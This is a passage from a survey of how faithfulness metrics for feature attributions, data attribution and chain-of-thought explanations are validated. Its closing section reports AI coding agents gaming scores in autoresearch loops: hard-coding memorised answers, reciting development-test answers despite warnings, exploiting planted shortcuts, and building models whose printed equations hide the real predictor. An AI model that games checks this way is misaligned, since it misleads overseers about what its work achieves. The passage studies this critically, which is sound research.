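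Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on new examples. It did about as well with coefficients learned from a general set of instructions as with coefficients learned from the task at hand, which makes memorisation an unlikely explanation. They also measured the top-k drop, how far the log-probability of the answer falls without the k highest-scoring sources. On both metrics, AT2 beat averaged attention and gradients, and roughly matched a method that reruns the model many times for every answer.

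Both metrics remove a source by blocking attention to it, as AT2's training does. In tests by Hase and colleagues, this was one of the less disruptive ways to remove text, but if the model responds oddly to it, neither metric would reveal the problem.

A test that checks answers against known correct ones is more independent. Each HotpotQA question comes with several passages, most of them irrelevant, and answering it requires two of them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept only the passages that AT2 ranked highest and had the model answer again. The answers improved, and by more than when the passages were chosen by averaged attention or by a method that used 32 reruns per question. This is a practical gain but not quite a test of attribution, because keeping the relevant passages would help even if the model had ignored them the first time.

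### How luck in training lowers the score

Training the same model twice on the same data gives different results, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. No attribution can predict this noise. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, work out how much it lowers the correlation:

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

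R is the number of retraining runs averaged for each subset. λ is the variance due to noise divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. With their estimates of λ, a perfect attribution would get the following scores:

| Dataset and model | λ | One run per subset | Five runs per subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| WikiText-2, GPT-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
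| QNLI, BERT | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

A method with a true correlation of 0.50 on CIFAR-10 would score 0.24 with one run per subset and 0.39 with five. A paper that used more runs could therefore report a much higher score than an older paper even if its attributions were no better. If two methods are scored against the same retrained models, noise lowers both scores by the same factor. Their ranking should stay the same, but the gap between them shrinks and is easier to mistake for chance.

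Vary and colleagues correct for this by running each subset at least twice, estimating the noise from the differences and subtracting it. A related method reproduces the usual five-run score with a half to a fifth as many training runs. Vary and colleagues also correct a bias from using too few subsets. For weak correlations, their formula implies that the score is about 20% too low on average with four subsets and about 1% too low with 100. Testing more outputs doesn't remove this bias.

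Attributions are themselves noisy, and averaging them over several trained copies of the model raises LDS. A new method that averages over ten copies should therefore be compared with an old method that also averages over ten.

Some methods can exceed the limits in the table. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), which describes a software library for attribution, reports an LDS of 0.983 for MAGIC, measured by fine-tuning GPT-2 400 times. MAGIC calculates derivatives through the whole training process. SOURCE and EK-FAC, which rely on approximations, scored 0.387 and 0.257. MAGIC explains one training run, and the software reuses one random seed across subsets, so some of what is noise for other methods is probably predictable for MAGIC.

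### Settings that change the ranking

In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary settings can matter as much as the choice of method. Many gradient methods include a regularisation term, a small number that keeps the calculation stable. Raising it from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled one method's LDS. The best settings also varied between datasets. Taking gradients from the model after five rounds of training worked best on handwritten digits but poorly on photographs.

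Settings can also interact. TRAK compresses gradients to save memory, and earlier work had found, puzzlingly, that keeping more detail lowered its LDS. Wang and colleagues found that the regularisation had been too weak. When it was strong enough, keeping more detail raised the LDS.

A new method can score higher because its developers tuned it carefully and left the other methods on default settings. Most users can't tune on the linear datamodeling score (LDS), because they would have to retrain the model hundreds of times. Researchers who have already retrained the models for a benchmark can reuse them for tuning with little extra computation, but their results on that benchmark are then no longer held out. Wang and colleagues propose a rule that chooses the regularisation from the trained model alone, and in many of their tests it gave an LDS close to the best.

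### Attributions from a model that never saw the data

An auditor usually wants to explain one particular trained model, whereas LDS averages over models trained in the same way. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) shows how different these can be. The paper used TRAK to attribute the outputs of a fine-tuned GPT-2, once with gradients from that model and once with gradients from GPT-2 before fine-tuning. The earlier model's gradients gave the higher LDS, 0.182 against 0.161, even though that model had not been trained on the fine-tuning data. With some methods, even networks with random weights gave scores above zero.

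Similar examples tend to help one another in almost any model, so a method that recognises them can correctly predict a good deal about retraining. An LDS above zero is therefore weak evidence that an attribution reflects anything specific to the model in question. Running the same method on an untrained copy of the model would give a better baseline than random attribution scores do.

### Sources that matter together

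LDS also assumes that the effects of the sources add up. In the example with four batches, suppose A and B contain nearly the same reviews. Replacing B with C then raises the result from 0.85 to 0.90 when A is present, but lowers it from 0.70 to 0.60 when D is present. C would need a higher score than B to match the first change and a lower score to match the second. No set of fixed scores can therefore get a perfect LDS, however faithful it is, just as none could fit the review with two words praising the acting and two praising the plot.

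Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, replace the fixed scores with a tensor network, a compact learned function that can represent combinations of groups of training examples. They tested it on small transformers performing a chain of additions, with several groups of training data teaching the same step. When fitted to results for 1,024 of the roughly 17 million possible subsets, an additive model had a normalised prediction error of 0.669, compared with 0.071 for the best tensor network. They designed this task to have strong interactions, and the gains elsewhere were smaller. When they fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on facts linking sports and music, the share of variation predicted rose from 0.579 to 0.668. MAGIC's LDS of 0.983 also shows that additive scores are sometimes nearly enough.

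Better prediction didn't always lead to better choices. Heidari and colleagues had each model choose three groups of data for each of ten chains of additions. The tensor network with the lowest prediction error chose a set that covered every step for eight of the ten chains, the same number as the additive model. A polynomial model with an error of 0.342 did so for all ten.

### Finding the few examples that mattered

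A method can also have a high LDS and still miss the most important examples. Suppose five training examples each raise an output by 1, and 10,000 others each change it by 0.05, half up and half down. In random half-size subsets, an example with effect e adds about e²/4 to the variance of the output. The five important examples contribute 5/4 = 1.25, and the others contribute 10,000 × 0.0025 / 4 = 6.25.

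A method that gets all the small effects right but gives the five important examples a score of 0 would have a correlation of √(6.25/7.5) ≈ 0.91 with the measured outputs. A method that gets only those five right would have a correlation of √(1.25/7.5) ≈ 0.41, but it would be much more useful to someone asking why the model produced this output. How often the higher-scoring method is less useful depends on the data. Sun and colleagues report that each of their test examples relied on only a few training examples. In that case, LDS would depend more on those few.

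Li and colleagues' results for a small GPT-2 model show that the two goals can diverge. Besides LDS, they measured the tail-patch score by training the finished model for one more step on the 128 highest-scoring examples and recording how much more probable the target text became.

| Method | LDS × 100, before → after learning weights | Tail-patch score (%), before → after |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 6.3 → 9.2 | 4.66 → 5.60 |
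| LoGra | 11.4 → 12.9 | 6.34 → 6.54 |
| TRAK | 12.7 → 14.6 | 7.77 → 7.88 |
| EK-FAC | 15.1 → 18.3 | 5.54 → 6.09 |

EK-FAC had the highest LDS but came third on the tail-patch score. The learned weights improved both scores for every method, but by very different amounts. TRAK's LDS rose by about 15% and its tail-patch score by about 1%. The tail-patch score is also limited, because it measures the effect of training the model on the examples again, not the effect of leaving them out.

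Removing the data that an attribution method ranks highest and then retraining the model directly tests whether that data mattered. Quirke and colleagues did this for the method MAGIC, using a 7-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned on 130 million tokens, mostly from a dataset of hazardous knowledge. When they removed the 10% of tokens that MAGIC ranked as most influential, the model's loss on biosecurity questions rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%. The test takes only two extra training runs, but each run left out about 13 million tokens, so the result can't show whether MAGIC would find the handful of documents behind a single answer.

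## How can a metric itself be tested?

Researchers can test a metric on cases they have built so that they know the correct attribution in advance. If they check it against another metric instead, they then need evidence that the second metric measures faithfulness. Agreement between the two isn't sufficient evidence, because they may share a bias. For example, ROAD's two removal orders agreed fairly well, but both may favour smooth maps.

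The simplest test of a metric is whether it gives a meaningless explanation a bad score. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, applied this test to explanations that describe an image classifier's output in terms of learned concepts. Explanations built from random concepts should score as less faithful, but earlier measures failed this check. Passing it wouldn't prove much, since a metric can separate real explanations from random ones and still rank the real ones in the wrong order. To test the ranking, researchers need to know exactly what the model used.

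### A network with hand-set weights

Designing the data does not guarantee which features a network will use. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on artificial images in which objects in the centre and at the edge were both meant to determine the label. The network reached 100% accuracy but relied only on the objects at the edge. An attribution that followed the design of the images would have wrongly credited the objects in the centre as well.

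They therefore set the network's weights by hand as well. Their main network looks at coloured patches on a plain background and names the most common patch colour. It has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters, and works like this:

1. A detector for each colour checks a pixel's red, green and blue values. It counts the matches and outputs max(0, matches − 2), which is 1 if all three values match and 0 otherwise.
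2. The next layers count the pixels of each colour.
3. The network picks the colour with the highest count.

Every pixel in a patch affects the result, and pixels of the same colour affect it equally, so the correct attribution is known for every image.

Zhang and colleagues added optional channels that respond to any colour outside the designed set and connected them at random to the counting layers, to imitate the unpredictable way trained networks react to unfamiliar values. They then ranked attribution methods by how well each matched the correct attribution, ranked them again by three removal metrics, and compared the rankings. One of the metrics, Sensitivity-N, removes random sets of N pixels and checks whether the changes in output follow the sets' total attribution scores.

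| Metric | Rank correlation with the true ranking, with the effect | Without the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.65 | 0.81 |

With the effect, insertion's ranking of the methods was almost unrelated to the true ranking. Even without it, the correlation was only 0.42, but some of that gap may come from the researchers' F1 score, which depends on the size of the attribution scores, while insertion depends only on their order. Suppose 100 pixels matter equally. One map gives them all a score of 1, another gives one of them 1 and the rest 0.1, and both maps give every other pixel 0. Both maps do equally well on insertion, but their F1 scores are 1 and about 0.2.

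The same network also exposed faults in attribution methods. An optimised mask found most of the pixels that supported the answer but highlighted many others too. Integrated gradients failed with a black baseline but passed when the baseline was the true background colour, a very dark grey. A user could not make the same correction for a photograph, which has no true background colour.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their network doesn't fully resemble a trained one. If a method fails on it, the method doesn't work on all networks of this type, but a pass is weak evidence that the method works on other networks. The results for metrics are harder to generalize, because the researchers chose how strongly unfamiliar colours would disrupt the network, and real models vary a lot in how strongly unfamiliar inputs disrupt them. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of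 Attribution Methods* counted a sentence as out-of-distribution if the model found it less probable than 99% of the original sentences. In one comparison, masking the important words made 94.8% of sentences out-of-distribution for an instruction-following model, but none for a version fine-tuned on the task. When another language model filled the gaps with fluent text, the figures were 1.4% and 1.1%.

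### Planting a feature that the model must use

Another approach uses an ordinary trained network but changes the data so that only one feature is useful. Zhou and colleagues randomly relabelled photographs of easily confused bird species. They then altered every image with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark, blurring part of it or shifting its colours. The bird in a photograph no longer predicts its label, so a model that ignores the alteration would average only 50% accuracy on new images. A model that scores above 95% on a reasonable number of them must be using the alteration.

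Some earlier datasets lacked this guarantee. One paired dogs and birds with matching backgrounds, and its creators expected a correct attribution to highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues found that a model trained on those images also did well on the animals alone, so an attribution that highlighted the animals might have been correct.

They also allow for models that use the absence of a feature. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom, a model can recognise a negative image by the lack of a watermark at the top. They therefore accept attributions to any area that some alteration could have changed.

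Of the 100 trained models, 70 passed 95% accuracy. None of the five attribution methods tested on these models consistently placed nearly all of its attribution in the right area. SHAP did best, averaging 69%, but the area covered 40% of the image on average, so a map of random scores would have got about 40%. Some of the other 31% may have been correct, because a model can be 95% accurate and still let the bird's plumage shift its confidence a little.

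The clues that Zhou and Shah planted in film reviews can also test the comprehensiveness and sufficiency metrics. Their search easily beat LIME and SHAP on both metrics but was clearly better at finding the clues in only one of five cases. Among reasonably good attributions, then, a higher score was only weak evidence of greater accuracy.

Planted features are unusually easy to find because the model has one strong signal and no other useful ones, whereas a model trained on real data combines many weak, overlapping signals. A method that finds planted features may therefore still fail on harder cases, though one that misses them is unlikely to do well there. The test also can't detect mistakes inside the right area. If a model recognises a watermark by one corner, an attribution that highlights the opposite corner still gets a perfect score.

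### Metrics for written reasoning

Language models also produce explanations by writing out their reasoning before an answer, which is known as a chain of thought. A chain of thought consists of sentences rather than feature scores, so results about it don't apply directly to attributions. But researchers have put a lot of work into testing metrics for chains of thought, and many of these metrics also remove or alter something and check whether the answer changes.

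Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, created known answers by editing what a model believes. Asked whether Rihanna is a singer, a model edited to treat her as a researcher should answer no, and so should one edited to treat her as a lawyer. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is faithful to the first model but not to the second. A good metric, applied to the first model, should score this explanation above one that calls her a lawyer. The *diagnosticity* of a metric is how often it gets such pairs right:

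diagnosticity = share of pairs in which the faithful explanation scores higher

Guessing would give 0.5. The table has the results for two tasks and two models, Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (9 billion):

| What the metric does | Fact-checking, Qwen | Fact-checking, Gemma | Counting objects, Qwen | Counting objects, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces the reasoning with dots | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.432 | 0.266 |
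| Cuts the reasoning short | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.468 | 0.286 |
| Adds mistakes to the reasoning | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.579 | 0.417 |
| Paraphrases the reasoning | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.609 | 0.581 |
| Compares which input words influenced the answer and the reasoning | 0.559 | 0.598 | 0.539 | 0.506 |

On the same task, replacing the reasoning with dots was the best test for one model and the worst for the other. Zaman and Srivastava suspect that truncated text can be out-of-distribution, so the answer may change for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. Paraphrasing avoids this problem and was the most reliable test, but it was significantly better than guessing in only five of eight combinations of task and model.

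Two other metrics scored between 0 and 0.08, far below what guessing would score, because they rate explanations so coarsely that the two explanations usually tie, and a tie counts as a failure. On fact-checking with Qwen, the metric that uses dots scored 0.008 when it gave a yes-or-no verdict and 0.824 when it measured the change in the answer's probability.

These known answers also depend on whether the edits worked. Zaman and Srivastava mostly edited the models by putting the new facts in the prompt, and they wrote most of the explanations themselves. They checked whether each model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation. The models nearly always did for fact-checking, but less than half the time for a task about analogies between capital cities. The labels for that task may often be wrong, so a metric's score on it shows very little about the metric's quality.

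In *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026) designed tasks in which the output reveals which intermediate steps the model must have carried out. This let them label 3,066 chains of thought from ten models without editing the models. They report AUROC, the probability that a metric scores a randomly chosen faithful example higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one. Most metrics were close to 0.5. The best reached 0.70 for whole chains, and a different metric reached 0.59 for single steps, but neither did well in the other setting. Sun cautions that this kind of known answer depends on the tasks used to obtain it, and may not generalise to other tasks or models.

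### A metric that ranks explanations backwards

People can also label the reasoning by hand. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, used labels from FaithCoT-Bench, a collection of reasoning texts that human annotators had marked as faithful or unfaithful. They examined a metric that removes one step of the reasoning at a time. For T steps,

score = (1/T) × sum over steps of |P(answer with all steps) − P(answer without this step)|

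A high score is supposed to mean that the model relied on its stated steps. But the metric's AUROC for separating faithful from unfaithful texts was 0.349, well below the 0.5 expected by chance, so the unfaithful texts usually scored higher.

Their explanation is that a model that has really solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing, while a justification made up to fit a particular answer may fail more easily. The average scores for texts with correct answers support this, at 0.230 for faithful texts and 0.405 for unfaithful ones. Comprehensiveness had the same problem with the film review that contained two words of praise.

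Human labels are weaker evidence than a designed network, because annotators can't observe the model's computation either. They may have marked reasoning as unfaithful partly because it was bad, and 69% of the texts they marked as unfaithful had wrong answers. Predicting the labels from whether the answer was wrong gave an AUROC of 0.696, better than any of the metrics. A language model prompted to judge the reasoning reached 0.771 on the same texts, but it may just react to the same surface features as the annotators. Angdembay and colleagues also found the backwards ranking on texts that they labelled by checking whether a hint in the prompt had changed the model's answer, so the ranking doesn't depend only on the human labels.

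Tests based on hints usually count reasoning as unfaithful if the model follows a hint without mentioning it. But *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) found that an unmentioned hint can still influence the answer through the written reasoning. Someone also has to decide what counts as mentioning a hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three classifiers to the same reasoning texts and concluded that a model has no single, objective faithfulness figure.

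### One word for several properties

The metrics may also disagree because they measure different things. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) optimised language models for one kind of reasoning metric to see whether they would also improve on others. They conclude that the metrics measure different aspects of faithfulness and that researchers should evaluate them together.

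Shanklin and colleagues reach a similar view about attributions. They describe a metric by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They rewrote eight metrics in this form, including these:

| Metric | Altered inputs | Favourable response | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | The text without the highlighted words | Confidence falls a lot | Single result |
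| Insertion | Only the top-ranked features, at many cut-offs | Confidence is high | Average |
| Infidelity | Randomly altered copies | The change is close to the one the scores predict | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | The input without random sets of features | Bigger drops for sets with higher total scores | Correlation |

An example from their proof shows how far apart the metrics can be. A classifier is fully confident about a text with four words. The table gives the results, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, for three explanations that each highlight two words:

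| Highlighted words | Confidence with only these words | Confidence without them | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Sufficiency ranks the pair of words 2 and 3 first, while comprehensiveness ranks the pair of words 3 and 4 first. Both rank the pair of words 1 and 2 last. Yet removing each word on its own lowers the confidence by 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, respectively. An attribution with exactly those scores would put words 1 and 2 at the top and get a perfect infidelity of 0 for single-word removals. The confidences are exact, so better measurement wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

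Known-answer tests mostly avoid this difficulty because their designers keep the cases simple. In the network that counts colours, each pixel of the winning colour adds the same amount, so the answer depends on the same pixels that support it. A hand-built network with four interacting words could have several correct attributions, each for a different claim about the model.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the intended use should decide which claim matters. They discuss a procedure by Wells Fargo researchers that uses Shapley values to choose the reasons given for a loan refusal. Shapley values divide a joint effect among the factors that produce it. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley values are then 2, 2, 3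 and 2.5, so a notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If the figure for credit use were a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone also has a flaw. If two factors can each trigger the same penalty, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would be blamed. Shanklin and colleagues don't settle which rule is better for these notices.

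Their argument covers metrics that judge an explanation by the model's outputs. Zhang and Mcmillan's test with missing channels assumes that a faithful explanation must follow the model's internal computation. Someone who shares that assumption has a deeper disagreement about what faithfulness is, and choosing a use for the explanation wouldn't necessarily resolve it.

### What some attributions can't reveal

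Once someone has decided what an attribution should reveal, it may turn out that a popular type of attribution can't reveal it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider questions such as whether a slightly higher income would improve an applicant's chance of a loan. Their main theorem covers attribution methods with two properties:

- Completeness: the scores add up to the model's output for this input minus its average output over a baseline.
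- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both. Suppose a model's only feature is income, with the applicant's income at 1 and the baseline at 0. Completeness then fixes the score at f(1) − f(0). One model has f(z) = z. Another rises from 0 at z = 0 to 1.5 at z = 0.5, then falls to 1 at z = 1. Income gets a score of 1 in both models, but earning slightly more helps the applicant in the first and hurts in the second.

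The theorem needs two conditions. The baseline must include values outside the range of changes that the user is asking about, as 0 is here. The possible models must also include functions made of straight pieces, like the second model, which ordinary neural networks can represent. Suppose a user then looks only at the attribution and decides whether the output rises or falls with income. Let sensitivity be the lowest probability of a correct answer over all models where it rises, and specificity the lowest over all models where it falls. Then

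sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin toss already gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

This result concerns the worst case, and training might rarely produce such awkward models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For a simple family of curves, they proved that the sign of the attribution disagrees with the direction of the curve more than a quarter of the time. They then trained networks on eight datasets and tested whether attributions could show if increasing a feature would raise the output, and if the output depended on the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image test was hard because it treated each pixel as a separate feature and changed one at a time.

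None of this refutes SHAP's underlying claim about how to divide the gap between an output and a baseline. The theorem also covers optimised masks and trained explainers only if they are complete and linear. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives a different impossibility result, that scores for single features can't represent very simple functions with one group of correlated features. Scores for groups of features can represent these functions.

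Bilodeau and colleagues leave several options open. The gradient reliably answers questions about sufficiently small changes, and for a linear model all the methods they tested give the right answer. For larger changes in a complicated model, they suggest defining the question precisely and then querying the model directly. To find out whether it depends on a feature, a user can try n random values within a distance δ of the current one and check whether the output ever moves by more than ε. If the output can't change faster than a known rate L, this never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real dependence with probability

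1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries are enough for a 92% chance of detection. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may matter together. For ten pixels of a possible watermark, a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries.

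## What happens when AI agents improve the methods?

AI agents can make a method much better, and they can also game its metric, sometimes in the same run. An agent here is a language model that edits files, runs programs and acts on the results without waiting for a person. Developers now use agents to design interpretable models, explain circuits and do alignment research, and they usually give the agent a score as feedback.

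### Edit, run, keep, repeat

Many of these systems follow a pattern called autoresearch:

1. The agent reads the current code and a log of earlier attempts, then proposes a change.
2. It runs the changed code and measures the score.
3. It keeps the change if the score improves, and otherwise restores the old code.
4. It repeats this, often hundreds of times, with nobody watching.

An agent that keeps only the changes that raise the score is optimising the metric, even though no gradient passes through it. It can also exploit things that gradient descent can't, for example by reading the evaluation script, finding out which examples the method gets wrong and writing a special case for each. Some of its gains will also be luck, since it often judges a change by a single noisy run, as *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) points out.

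*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of this on a task from the team's own app, which uses an error-filled transcript to work out which Quran verses someone recited. In their first study, they scored the agents on the recordings the agents were practising on, and the error report printed the right answer after each mistake. The average error was 0.078 for Claude Code and 0.007 for OpenAI's Codex. But Codex's three final programs each had between 19 and 41 verse numbers written into the code, many of them memorised answers, while Claude's programs had none.

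For a second study, the researchers set aside 107 recordings, told the agents about them, stopped printing the answers and isolated the runs from one another. Codex stopped memorising. Its programs also identified and split the verses in new recordings better than Claude's, with an average error of 0.085 against 0.121, although one of Codex's programs failed to reject a recording that wasn't a recitation. The agent that had gamed the first metric was therefore also very good at the task. The study can't show which change stopped the memorising, because all four were made at once and each agent had three runs.

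*Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran much longer loops on four language-model tasks. By round 300, the gains inside the loop were 2.0 to 2.6 times as large as the gains on held-out tests. The agents kept editing different lines of code, but their edits increasingly made the same few kinds of change. Not all of the gap is gaming, because the held-out tests used different datasets, where even a real improvement would probably shrink.

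### Models that a language model can read

Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, used the loop to design regression models, which predict a number from a table of features. They wanted models that predict accurately and that a language model can understand from a printed description. For example, a simple model might print

y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01

A language model receives only this text and a question, such as what the described model predicts when x₀ is 2 and the other features are 0 (the right answer is 5.97). Other questions are about which feature matters most or which are irrelevant, so the printed description also serves as an attribution. The interpretability score is the share of these tests that the language model, usually GPT-4o, passes.

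Singh and colleagues wrote 200 tests. They let the agents, Claude Code and Codex, use 43 during development and held out the other 157. Across nine runs, the agents produced 467 working models, which Singh and colleagues compared with 16 existing ones.

One of the best evolved models, HingeEBM, passed 71% of the held-out tests and predicted almost as accurately as TabPFN, an accurate but opaque existing model that passed only 17%. Ordinary linear regression passed 69%, but its predictions were much less accurate.

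### Recited answers

Some of the evolved models scored well on the development tests but far worse on the held-out ones, most noticeably those that Codex produced at its highest effort setting. Singh and colleagues read the descriptions these models printed and found that many just repeated answers to the development tests.

The agents' instructions had told them not to do this, but such warnings seem to have little effect. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents prediction tasks with planted shortcuts that raise the public score but fail on hidden data. The agents gamed the score in 60.2% of runs without a warning and 54.0% with one.

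Without the suspicious models, the development and held-out scores had a correlation of 0.65 over 228 results. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that most of the models generalise, but removing the models with the largest gaps was bound to raise the correlation.

The gap between the two scores isn't a clean measure of gaming either. Singh and colleagues describe the split as random, but their appendix shows 26 or 27 held-out tests in each of six categories, which a random split would almost never produce. The development set is less balanced, with 17 tests in one category and two in each of two others. The held-out tests may also be harder. Across all models, old and new, the pass rate was 98% for ranking the top three features in the development set, but 48% for listing the top two in the held-out set. The existing models can't have been designed around the tests, so the drop in their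 scores would show how much of the gap comes from difficulty. The recited answers are stronger evidence of gaming, because the researchers could read what the agent had done.

### Changing the evaluator and the data

Singh and colleagues checked their evaluation pipeline with two ablations. In the first, they replaced GPT-4o with other language models. The original scores had a correlation of 0.83 with GPT-5.4's scores and 0.85 with those from Claude Haiku 4.5, which used a reworded prompt. GPT-5.4 was stricter, partly because it declined to answer when the description lacked the information, whereas GPT-4o sometimes guessed correctly. The evolved models still offered the best combinations of accuracy and interpretability, even when GPT-5.4 was the evaluator during the search itself. In that case, however, the most readable model passed 73% of the held-out tests, not far above linear regression's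 69%.

The second ablation tested the predictions of 103 evolved models on 16 new datasets. The evolved models again gave the best combinations, and the old and new accuracy rankings of the 41 models that could be matched correlated at 0.78.

These results make it unlikely that the gains depend on one evaluator or on the original datasets. But neither ablation tests whether the printed description matches the model that makes the predictions.

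### A simple equation with a hidden model behind it

HingeEBM first fits an equation that can bend at certain values. If the equation leaves enough variation unexplained, HingeEBM adds a second, more complicated model to correct the errors. The printed description leaves out the second model and replaces the bends with straight lines.

Singh and colleagues show what it prints for data they generated themselves. In this data, the output rises by 1.5 for each unit of x₂ above zero, but by only 0.3 for each unit below zero. HingeEBM printed

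y = 1.9688x₀ + 0.5194x₁ + 1.5351x₂ − 0.1190

A reader would expect the output to fall by about 1.54 when x₂ drops from 0 to −1, but in the data it falls by 0.3. Singh and colleagues describe the printed 1.54 as roughly the average effect, but it is close to the slope where x₂ is above zero.

Of the ten models that Singh and colleagues highlight, TeacherStudentRuleSpline has the highest held-out interpretability score, at 80%. It predicts batches of data with one model but prints an equation from a simpler model. Several runs arrived at this design independently.

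The scoring rewards this split because it measures accuracy and interpretability on different datasets. The accuracy score comes from 65 mostly real datasets, where a hidden model can help a lot. The interpretability tests use small artificial datasets, many generated by simple formulas, where the printed equation is often close to the full model. A model can therefore score well on accuracy with one part and on interpretability with another. Asking about the model's predictions on the real datasets might expose this, but more held-out questions of the same kind probably wouldn't.

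Singh and colleagues present the separate display as a design pattern, and a simplified description can be useful. But an attribution read from the equation describes that equation and may be wrong about the model that makes the predictions.

### Do the evolved models help with real analyses?

Singh and colleagues also tested whether the new models help agents analyse data. They used BLADE, a benchmark of 13 datasets, each with a research question and an analysis by human experts. GPT-4o compared each agent's analysis with the experts' and scored it from 1 to 10. The agents worked with standard tools, either alone or with a package of ten evolved models. In two control conditions, the prompt used the same wording to recommend an existing package, imodels or interpretML, instead.

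| Agent | Standard tools | With evolved models | Gain | Gain with imodels / interpretML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 4.36 | 7.52 | 72.5% | −1.8% / +2.1% |
| Copilot (Sonnet 4.5) | 5.37 | 7.90 | 47.0% | −2.4% / +3.4% |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 6.16 | 8.15 | 32.3% | not given |
| Codex (GPT-5.3) | 8.09 | 8.73 | 7.9% | +2.7% / +2.8% |

The controls are valuable because simply telling an agent to use a particular package might improve its analysis. This instruction had almost no effect on Copilot, but it may account for about a third of Codex's gain. Singh and colleagues say that results improved on all 13 datasets for every agent, but their table shows one small drop, from 7.9 to 7.7.

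This is good evidence of a practical improvement, because the agents that designed the models were not optimising for BLADE. It isn't completely independent, since GPT-4o graded both the analyses and most of the interpretability tests. The evolved package also came with instructions on how to use its models, which may have helped.

BLADE measures usefulness, which doesn't require faithfulness. On a mortgage dataset, HingeEBM's printed coefficients helped agents notice a small effect of gender, and Copilot's score with Gemini rose from 4.6 to 8.6. An equation can help an analyst find the right pattern in the data even if it leaves out part of how HingeEBM makes its predictions.

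### Agents that explain circuits

Other agents try to explain existing models. For *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built one on Claude Opus 4.1. It receives a circuit that researchers have already found, runs experiments on each component and describes what it does. Claude then groups components that seem to do the same job.

Haklay and colleagues tested the agent on six circuits with published explanations. GPT-5 judged which expert explanation was closest to each of the agent's. The agent often agreed with the experts, but so did a simpler system in which Claude received a fixed set of results and answered in one go. Designing its own experiments gave the agent no consistent advantage on this measure.

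The experts may have been wrong in some of the disagreements. For example, one published analysis describes an attention head as attending to the previous word. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the head gave the most attention to the previous word in only 42% of cases.

Some of the agreement may have come from memory. One of the circuits completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with *Mary*. When asked about this circuit, Claude listed its attention heads by number and described their roles without running any experiments. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of knowing it. The agent never mentioned during its analysis that it recognised the task, and mostly avoided the original paper's terms. Claude could often guess a plausible explanation even for circuits it didn't appear to remember.

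To test how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with shuffled copies. Its accuracy changed little until the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mix, then fell sharply, which shows that the agent used the evidence. At lower noise levels, it may have stayed accurate because it relied on memory or because the real pattern was still visible.

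### Swapping components

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no expert explanations. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping them should barely change the model's output. Each head has one set of weights that determines where it attends and another that determines what information it passes on. The test swaps each set separately and measures how far the model's next-word probabilities move:

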